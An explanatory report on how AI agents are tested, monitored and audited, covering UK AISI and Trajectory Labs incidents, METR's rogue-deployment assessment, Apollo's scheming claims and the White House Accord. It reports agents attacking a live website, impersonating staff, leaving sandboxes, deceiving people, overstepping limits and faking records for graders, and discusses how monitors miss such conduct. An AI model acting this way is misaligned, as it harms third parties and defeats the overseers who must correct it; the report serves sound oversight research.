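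An agent that believes it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. They recommend that testers still treat such attacks as important evidence of failure. An agent that concludes on such grounds that a person in a test is simulated might conclude the same about a real supplier.

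More realistic tests help to some extent. UK AISI improved the software environment of its tests until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary test tasks from real use. But when prompted, the models could still recognise alignment tests by the task itself. An invitation to steal from an employer is suspicious in any setting. Testers of a deployed agent may do better to start with records of its real work and change one detail, such as the bank account on an invoice.

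### Tests need their own safety rules

A realistic test can also harm real people. UK AISI discovered the July incident only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to catch agents going beyond their task, and some of the behaviour had occurred three days before the discovery.

Private testing firms have made similar mistakes. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a security company that runs such tests, traces a series of disclosures by its customers to one faulty test scenario. One customer was Meta, whose model reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

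In October another firm, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to attack its database and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognised the copy and twice returned to the real one. They did not access any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

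Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Consent presumably means asking the owner of any live system the agents might reach. That could have protected Epoch, but not the software maintainer in UK AISI's test, because nobody expected an agent to seek out a maintainer. Active monitoring has to catch such surprises in time to stop the run. Full reporting lets other testers learn from the details. Trajectory, for example, disclosed a gap in oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave.

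No regulator required either organisation to publish its report. Neely argues that knowing the other would publish disciplined each of them, though he concedes that two reports are thin evidence. This pressure also works only if the target notices the attack and can identify the attacker.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But Trajectory's agents detected that they were on a copy of Epoch's website, so stricter containment may make a test easier to recognise as a test.

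### Who tests agents now?

Government testing in Britain is voluntary. UK AISI, part of the science and technology department, tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on July 8 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already give the institute access to their recent core models before release. The institute often tests these models as agents, giving them tools and tasks with many steps. But it assembles those agents itself, so its results don't cover a particular company's logins, stored notes or payment limits.

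The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Developers take part in its pre-release testing voluntarily. A stronger system is possible, since Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) noted in August a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. But no pre-release programme can test the manufacturer's purchasing agent, because the manufacturer hasn't yet built anything on the new model.

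Private organisations test models under agreements with developers. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, using access to the model and some company information. It judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be verified. The evaluation concerned the model's ability to do AI research, so a deployer could not use it to determine whether an agent built on the model would respect a payment limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, at developers too, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

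Britain may eventually require testing by law. Narayan has declined to rule out legislation, but the government has not committed to it. According to eWEEK, any such law would have to specify whether tests cover only the base model or an agent with its tools, credentials, network access and permissions. A duty to test frontier models would apply to a few developers and leave the purchasing agent untested. If the law covered every agent, thousands of companies could have to run tests, and it would have to say how much an agent can change before it must be retested.

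Parliament could also have developers test each model with a standard set of tools and deployers test finished agents that can do serious damage. Hunt's list of actions that deserve extra scrutiny would be a reasonable place to start: moving money, deleting data, changing who has access to systems, exposing sensitive information and communicating with outsiders. He also suggests companies give agents read-only access at first and add narrow permissions gradually. The manufacturer could then see which invoices its agent would have paid before letting it pay any.

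## How much access do outside assessors need?

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute can examine an unreleased model only as deeply as its developer allows. Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

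The appropriate level of access depends on the claim being assessed. Checking whether customers can misuse a chatbot requires far less access than checking what a developer's agents did inside the company last month. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from least to most intrusive, and each kind is assumed to include those above it.

| Access | A claim the assessor can check | What remains untested |
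|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Customers can't easily get dangerous help from the product | What the model could do without the product's filters |
| Final model with safeguards off | The model can't carry out a given attack even when no filter stops it | Whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test |
| Visible reasoning | The model doesn't plan to cheat in its written reasoning | Whether training taught it to leave such plans out |
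| Checkpoints | A bad habit didn't appear or grow during training | What the model did in the developer's own runs |
| Training and internal-use transcripts | Agents didn't break the rules inside the company | Activity that is missing from the records |
| Staff interviews | The records are complete and people act on warnings | Whatever the staff don't know or won't discuss |

Assessors can learn almost nothing from the public interface about a developer's claim that its agents have never tried to get around their restrictions inside the company, because those agents may run on a different model with fewer safeguards. Yet most deployers, including the manufacturer with the purchasing agent, have no other access.

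With the safeguards off, a tester can see the model's unfiltered behavior and can build a simulation of the company around it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The results are evidence of how a model might behave in a real lab, not a record of what one has done there. The team also studied whether models could distinguish the tests from real use.

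Reading a model's reasoning can reveal its intentions as well as its actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that access to reasoning raised automated monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. It also notes that OpenAI's Astra model is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing tasks without any, so a model's reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence.

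Checkpoints help an assessor find out when a behaviour developed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what the user had asked for. Outside testers of GPT-5 had early checkpoints, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But many outside tests have covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it would not have had a pre-release test.

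Only transcripts from training and internal use provide direct evidence about the claim. An assessor who had read OpenAI's transcripts in May might have noticed the agent that tried to reach the internet to finish a spreadsheet. But transcripts can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research estimated that the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were missing about 10% of agent activity, because some computing environments had reset and some runs had ended early.

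Staff can help an assessor find such gaps. During that investigation, the assessors asked how OpenAI had built its datasets and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Testing a developer's internal monitoring also depends on inside knowledge, because an outsider can't easily tell which activity the monitors miss.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on several of these kinds of access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and examined all of each company's internal use of AI rather than a single model before its release.

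Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

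METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth, and could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

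METR says its access let it publish this conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Some of the evidence still rested on the companies' word. METR argued that monitors could probably rely on the models' reasoning, partly because the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. But training can also shape reasoning by accident. Charnock and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on a model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. A developer could honestly deny doing this on purpose, and an assessor would need the training records to discover the error.

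The conclusion is also old for this field. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Silent exit, redaction and approval

The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed companies' approval to publish certain reports.

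But the companies did control which non-public information went into the public report. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided what METR could disclose. Before approving any disclosure, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. A company that disliked its private report could also have left to avoid a bad public one.

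Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Partly to maintain good working relationships, it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes the report more credible, but readers still have to trust its judgment about what the missing details would have added.

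Other assessments gave the developer more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report for a later assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions, but even an unused veto can influence what a reviewer writes. The reviewers expect different terms in future, because they had agreed to this work before Anthropic announced its new programme for independent evaluators.

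### METR's proposal and Apollo's four claims

In October, METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of their most advanced AI. The process would begin with a survey of the misbehaviour that developers have already recorded. Assessors would then test whether that record understates the risk.

The survey requires access to incident reports, flagged transcripts and the staff who reviewed them. The survey alone could mislead, because a developer with poor monitoring would have a short list of incidents and look safe. The follow-up test requires access to unflagged material. Suppose a developer has recorded 40 cases of misbehaviour in a million transcripts. Assessors draw 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random, study them closely and find 2 more cases. That suggests the developer missed about 200 cases and recorded one in six. The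 estimate is rough, since finding 2 cases in the sample is consistent with anything from about 24 to 720 missed cases.

A random sample can also miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. To look for it, assessors need checkpoints they can test in difficult situations, such as a task with no permitted solution, and enough computing power to run many attempts.

Reading transcripts also takes computing. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $300 per transcript, and at that rate 10,000 transcripts would cost about $3 million. The attack's transcripts were exceptionally long, so ordinary ones should cost much less, but an assessor with no computing budget would still see very little, even with permission to read everything.

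An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 30, 2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo concentrates on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer didn't intend. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

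A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make. They concern attempts by a model to subvert the methods that its developer uses to align and control it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
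3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that involved subversion.

Checking the first claim requires access to training data, reward records and checkpoints. An assessor could check much of the second with access to only the model and its reasoning. A single transcript could disprove the third, but no sample of transcripts can prove it, because "never" applies to every run. Checking the fourth requires access to the developer's monitoring.

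METR's approach is better for estimating how much misbehaviour a developer has missed, while Apollo's makes the developer commit to a statement that an assessor can show to be false. But Apollo's approach depends heavily on definitions. Before calling the third claim false, an assessor would have to decide whether faking transcript entries with an automated grader in mind, as some agents did in July, counts as subversion, whereas a survey could just record what the agents did.

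### The pledges of September 2026

After details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. He presented them as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they describe. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

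More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 18, 2026), an open letter on what such a promise should mean. They ask that evaluators get the same access as a company's own "highly privileged employees". This includes the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, as well as candid one-to-one conversations. They also ask that evaluators be free of ties that could bias their findings and safe from retaliation.

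Under the letter's proposal, companies could withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They could also redact public reports to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only for a limited time. Evaluators would have to be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say.

OpenAI published its own terms four days later. It named four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

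### What OpenAI granted in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four research organisations as assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
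| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Models' internal workings, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

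This access goes well beyond a public interface or a final checkpoint. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, which resembles the second step of its October proposal. Apollo's assignment covers its four claims almost word for word.

The access Transluce has is still less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In return, Transluce can report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but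 have not settled the details.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches its team. Von Arx also points out that no assessor can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. An assessor who could read those messages might discover a problem that nobody thought to put in a formal record. The messages might reveal something like the agents' message board, which OpenAI's responders noticed before its leaders did.

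An employee may hesitate to raise a concern if the company has to know about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to surprise it.

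Transluce accepted an even more consequential restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public therefore wouldn't learn what Transluce found about a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and could act on them, but outsiders would have no way to judge whether it should have acted.

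The Goodfire arrangement mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns, but advising a developer does little to help outsiders check the developer's claims.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI did not mention that promise and linked the programme to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments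 by AI companies. Six weeks and four months also fall far short of the continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

METR has since assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. That is a narrower subject than whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, which Amodei said embedded evaluators were meant to check.

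### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that this risk is partly a reason to have assessors work in the developer's office. Remote testing can expose login credentials over the internet, whereas an assessor in the office can use a company computer in a locked room. Bank inspectors from the European Central Bank work similarly, with read-only access to the relevant systems.

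Trade secrets are harder to protect, because assessors can't forget what they learn. They may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or pick up how engineers solve a common problem. Developers can escort assessors, keep them away from unrelated work and check what they take out of the building. They can also require assessors to wait before joining a competitor. US law imposes a similar one-year wait on certain senior bank examiners who want to work for a bank they have supervised. Developers' own employees often face no such wait, so an assessor under strict terms may pose less of a risk than an engineer thinking of changing jobs.

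Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some records altogether. Internal transcripts can contain customers' data, and staff messages contain personal matters unrelated to safety. The open letter makes an exception for customers' data, and a developer could remove that data before assessors read the transcripts. The developer could also share only the staff channels about incidents, monitoring and training runs. Assessors would then see less of Slack than an employee does, but that access would answer much of Von Arx's objection.

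An independent assessor can review sensitive training records and make only the conclusion public, as Apollo Research suggests. The public then has to trust the assessor, which is easier if the assessor can say what it asked to see and what the developer refused to show. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any additional request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the assessor. They also propose that assessors be allowed to state whether a redaction affects a report's conclusions.

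Developers may also worry about what assessors will find. An assessor might discover the failure of a safeguard that the company had publicly praised, and a court could later demand the assessor's records. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by keeping assessors out. Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk, including a clause that would let a developer withdraw before assessors publish anything. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company stop the public from learning about the failures that assessors are there to find.

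## Who may audit an AI company, and who checks the auditor?

Most people who read a favourable report on an AI company can't repeat the work behind it, so they have to trust whoever signed it. An audit is supposed to give them grounds for that trust. The auditor is independent of the company, tests it against criteria set in advance, and gathers enough evidence to support a conclusion. The auditor then signs an opinion and faces consequences for signing a bad one.

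| Element | In an audit of the purchasing agent | What exists for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A clerk must phone the supplier before the agent pays a new bank account | Private standards and each company's own policies |
| Evidence | Payment logs, bank statements and tests with forged invoices | Whatever the company records and agrees to show |
| Independence | The auditor didn't design the payment controls | A standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, but no general rule |
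| Signed opinion | A named person concludes that the company did or did not follow the phone rule in June | Certificates for some deployed agents and research reports on a few developers |
| Consequences | A careless auditor can lose the right to practise | No dedicated licence to lose, though some auditors hold accreditation or belong to an older profession |

METR's Frontier Risk Report has several of these elements. METR set its question beforehand, gathered evidence inside four companies and published a conclusion. But there was no agreed limit on the risk of a rogue deployment, so no company could pass or fail.

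*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protections. Researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. An auditor may therefore risk more by reporting a finding the company dislikes than by reporting a careless one. Diakopoulos points out that outsiders can audit a system before its release only if the developer invites them or the law requires it. In the United States, they still depend mostly on invitations.

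### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

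1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
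4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

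The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

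Each company will have to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to apply, and it will write those standards itself. If the auditor checks only whether controls work "as intended", a company can pass with controls designed to do very little.

OpenAI's loss of its package service in June shows why an audit should cover what staff do after monitoring detects a problem. The monitoring tool worked, but staff let the run continue. An auditor who asked only about detection might have been satisfied. A criterion such as "staff stop any run in which agents communicate without permission" would have exposed the failure.

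The accord doesn't specify which models or internal uses the auditor must examine. It also sets no technical standard, and Stan notes that it sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Their reports go to the board committee. The signatories expect the arrangement to give the public confidence, but they didn't promise to publish any results. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's earlier article, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

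OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the accord, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to include them. The accord may therefore cover researchers who have set their own questions and will not sign an opinion against fixed criteria. Their work could easily go deeper than a formal audit, but readers could not compare it with an audit of Google or Meta.

Audit firms have been quick to criticise these gaps. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful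 auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both have a commercial interest in the rules they want. Strict qualifications would bring work to firms that already hold them and keep out cheaper competitors. Desai's criticism is still correct, and anyone can check it against the two pages of the accord.

### Illinois and the EU

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits a legal duty. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

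An annual audit is better suited to examining how a developer makes decisions than to certifying its latest model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release three models between annual audits. They also argue that audit findings stay valid for different lengths of time. Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods and developers change the model. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and a company's arrangements for who can stop a release may last for years.

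The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for independent external evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks. It allows exceptions, including when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The code also has a commitment on internal assurance. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company must decide who will assess its risk management and report the results to the board. It can use its own staff, outsiders or both.

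Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, and they can report to the board without going through the managers they examine. They are still employees, though, and may find it hard to stay independent at a fast-moving company led by its founder. They could help an outside auditor find the right records, but a public that distrusts the company has little reason to accept their word in place of the outside auditor's.

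### What does a certificate show about one agent?

None of these commitments requires anyone to audit the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The manufacturer can choose to buy a certificate, and there are two main kinds.

One type of audit covers the organisation's management system, meaning its policies and procedures for handling AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for such systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify them. A certificate is evidence that the manufacturer has a process for assessing risk, but the certifier need not have tested how the purchasing agent responds to a forged invoice.

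The other kind covers the agent itself. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, such as those for security. The package includes quarterly retesting, according to Desai.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives an example close to the purchasing agent's work, in which an agent might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. Under AIUC-1, the assessor looks for evidence that the system approves and validates tools, limits transactions and records every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions. For the purchasing agent, the tester might send a $5,200 payment to a tool with a $5,000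 limit.

Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control in this example, so the purchasing agent might satisfy the other controls and still change a supplier's bank account without asking anyone. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the agent stayed within its permissions, so an assessor who tested only whether it obeyed its limits would have found nothing wrong.

Suppose an assessor certifies the purchasing agent on March 2. The certificate shows that one version of the agent, with one set of instructions, tools and permissions, met certain criteria in the assessor's tests. On March 4 the software vendor updates the harness, and on March 9 the manufacturer raises the payment limit to $20,000. The certificate may still be valid, but the assessor has never examined the agent with these changes.

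AIUC recommends reassessment after any material change, including changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory. An assessor could retest only the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unchanged. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which changes are material. A popular harness with more than two releases a day would go through over 180 between quarterly tests. No assessor could examine them all, and most will make no difference to payments.

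AIUC also wants auditors to rely on records of what an agent did, including approvals and tool calls, and to treat the agent's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. That seems right for a routine payment audit, because the manufacturer's auditor mainly needs to know whether a clerk phoned the supplier. METR, however, needed the reasoning to study why agents attacked Hugging Face.

AIUC also has an interest in this, because more frequent and more specific assessments mean more business for its standard. But it leaves the final decision to the deployer. An assessor reports what the tests showed, and the manufacturer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

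### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too simple when AI does some of the auditing. An outside firm with no financial tie to its client may still use the same model as the agent it audits, and the two are then likely to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol gives an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

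| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do auditor and agent share? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family, instructions and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with hashes that an outsider has witnessed |
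| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and separate access to the data | Records from protected hardware that proves which program made them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even a regulator's own auditor gets 0 overall if it uses the client's model to read the agent's account of itself.

Suppose the manufacturer wants an audit of the purchasing agent's payments for June. It hires an outside firm, which uses an AI auditor to recheck every invoice. The AI auditor runs on the same model as the purchasing agent and connects to the mailbox through the same software. The protocol has seven steps:

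1. **Inventory.** The firm lists the purchasing agent's model, tools, logins and memory, and does the same for its own AI auditor.
2. **Control.** It records who hires, pays and instructs each party. The manufacturer pays an outside firm, so the grade is 2.
3. **Shared parts.** The two agents have the same model and connecting software, so the grade is 0. If the vendor had refused to disclose its model, the grade could not have exceeded 1.
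4. **Evidence.** The payment log has signatures, and an outsider holds its hashes, which earns a 2. The firm also records what the log leaves out.
5. **Testing.** The firm sends forged invoices to a copy of the agent, using a different model to write them.
6. **Opinion.** A named partner decides whether to sign. The AI auditor can't issue the opinion.
7. **Report.** The firm publishes its conclusion with the grades 2, 0 and 2, and an overall grade of 0.

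The evidence grade depends on the weakest record the opinion needs. If the firm also relied on a clerk's spreadsheet of phone calls to suppliers, that grade would fall to 0 as well.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a simple model to explain the overall score of 0 for an outside firm with tamper-evident logs. Suppose the purchasing agent receives 1,000 bad invoices and misses 100. They assume that, when two agents share a model, 90 of those 100 misses come from a weakness that both have, so the AI auditor misses the same 90. It catches nearly all of the other 10. They also assume that a client-paid firm reports 90% of what it catches, so about 9 of the 100 reach the report.

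If the firm switches to a different vendor's model and software, the number rises only to about 46, because models from different vendors also make many of the same mistakes. In earlier research, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. An ordinary program catches some errors better than any model. For example, a program that compares every payment with the supplier's recorded account would catch all the payments to altered accounts, as long as the agent can't edit that record.

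More copies of the same AI auditor would hardly help, since all of them would miss the same 90 invoices. This conclusion depends on how the model treats shared weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge an objection that the data on AI judges also fit a model in which no error is certain to be missed by every reviewer. A panel of nine reviewers would miss 4.64% of faults under their model and 0.94% under the alternative. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three reviewers to find out which model is closer to the truth.

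The most surprising result is that an internal team can outperform an outside firm. An internal team that uses a different vendor's model, fixed checks and well-protected records finds at least 52% of the missed faults of each type, while an outside firm that uses the client's model finds 9% for most types. A company that hires an outside firm for its name, without asking what tools it uses, may be buying the weaker audit.

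But these percentages come from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements. They assumed, for example, that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. For an internal team that uses the agent's own model and ordinary logs, the result is 5.9%, but other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and any errors that human auditors find on their own. It supports the warning about shared models much better than it supports any particular percentage.

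METR's study of the Hugging Face attack would probably get a low grade for shared parts, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. METR disclosed this, and the protocol would make such disclosures routine. Existing rules rarely require them. New York City, for example, has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it defines an auditor's independence only by the auditor's relationship with the company.

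### Money, friends and scarce experts

A long-standing worry about auditors is that their clients pay them. A firm that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. It can also please a client without writing anything false. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The problem is worse if the firm helped design the controls it is auditing.

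Charnock and colleagues propose minimum terms for evaluators working inside AI developers. The evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and never accept payment that depends on the result. US securities rules could serve as a model, since they already define which financial, employment and business relationships compromise the independence of a public company's auditor.

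An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR took no payment for its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see the model, which no other company could have given. The omissions from METR's Frontier Risk Report suggest that an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill can have much the same reason to be lenient as one who depends on its money.

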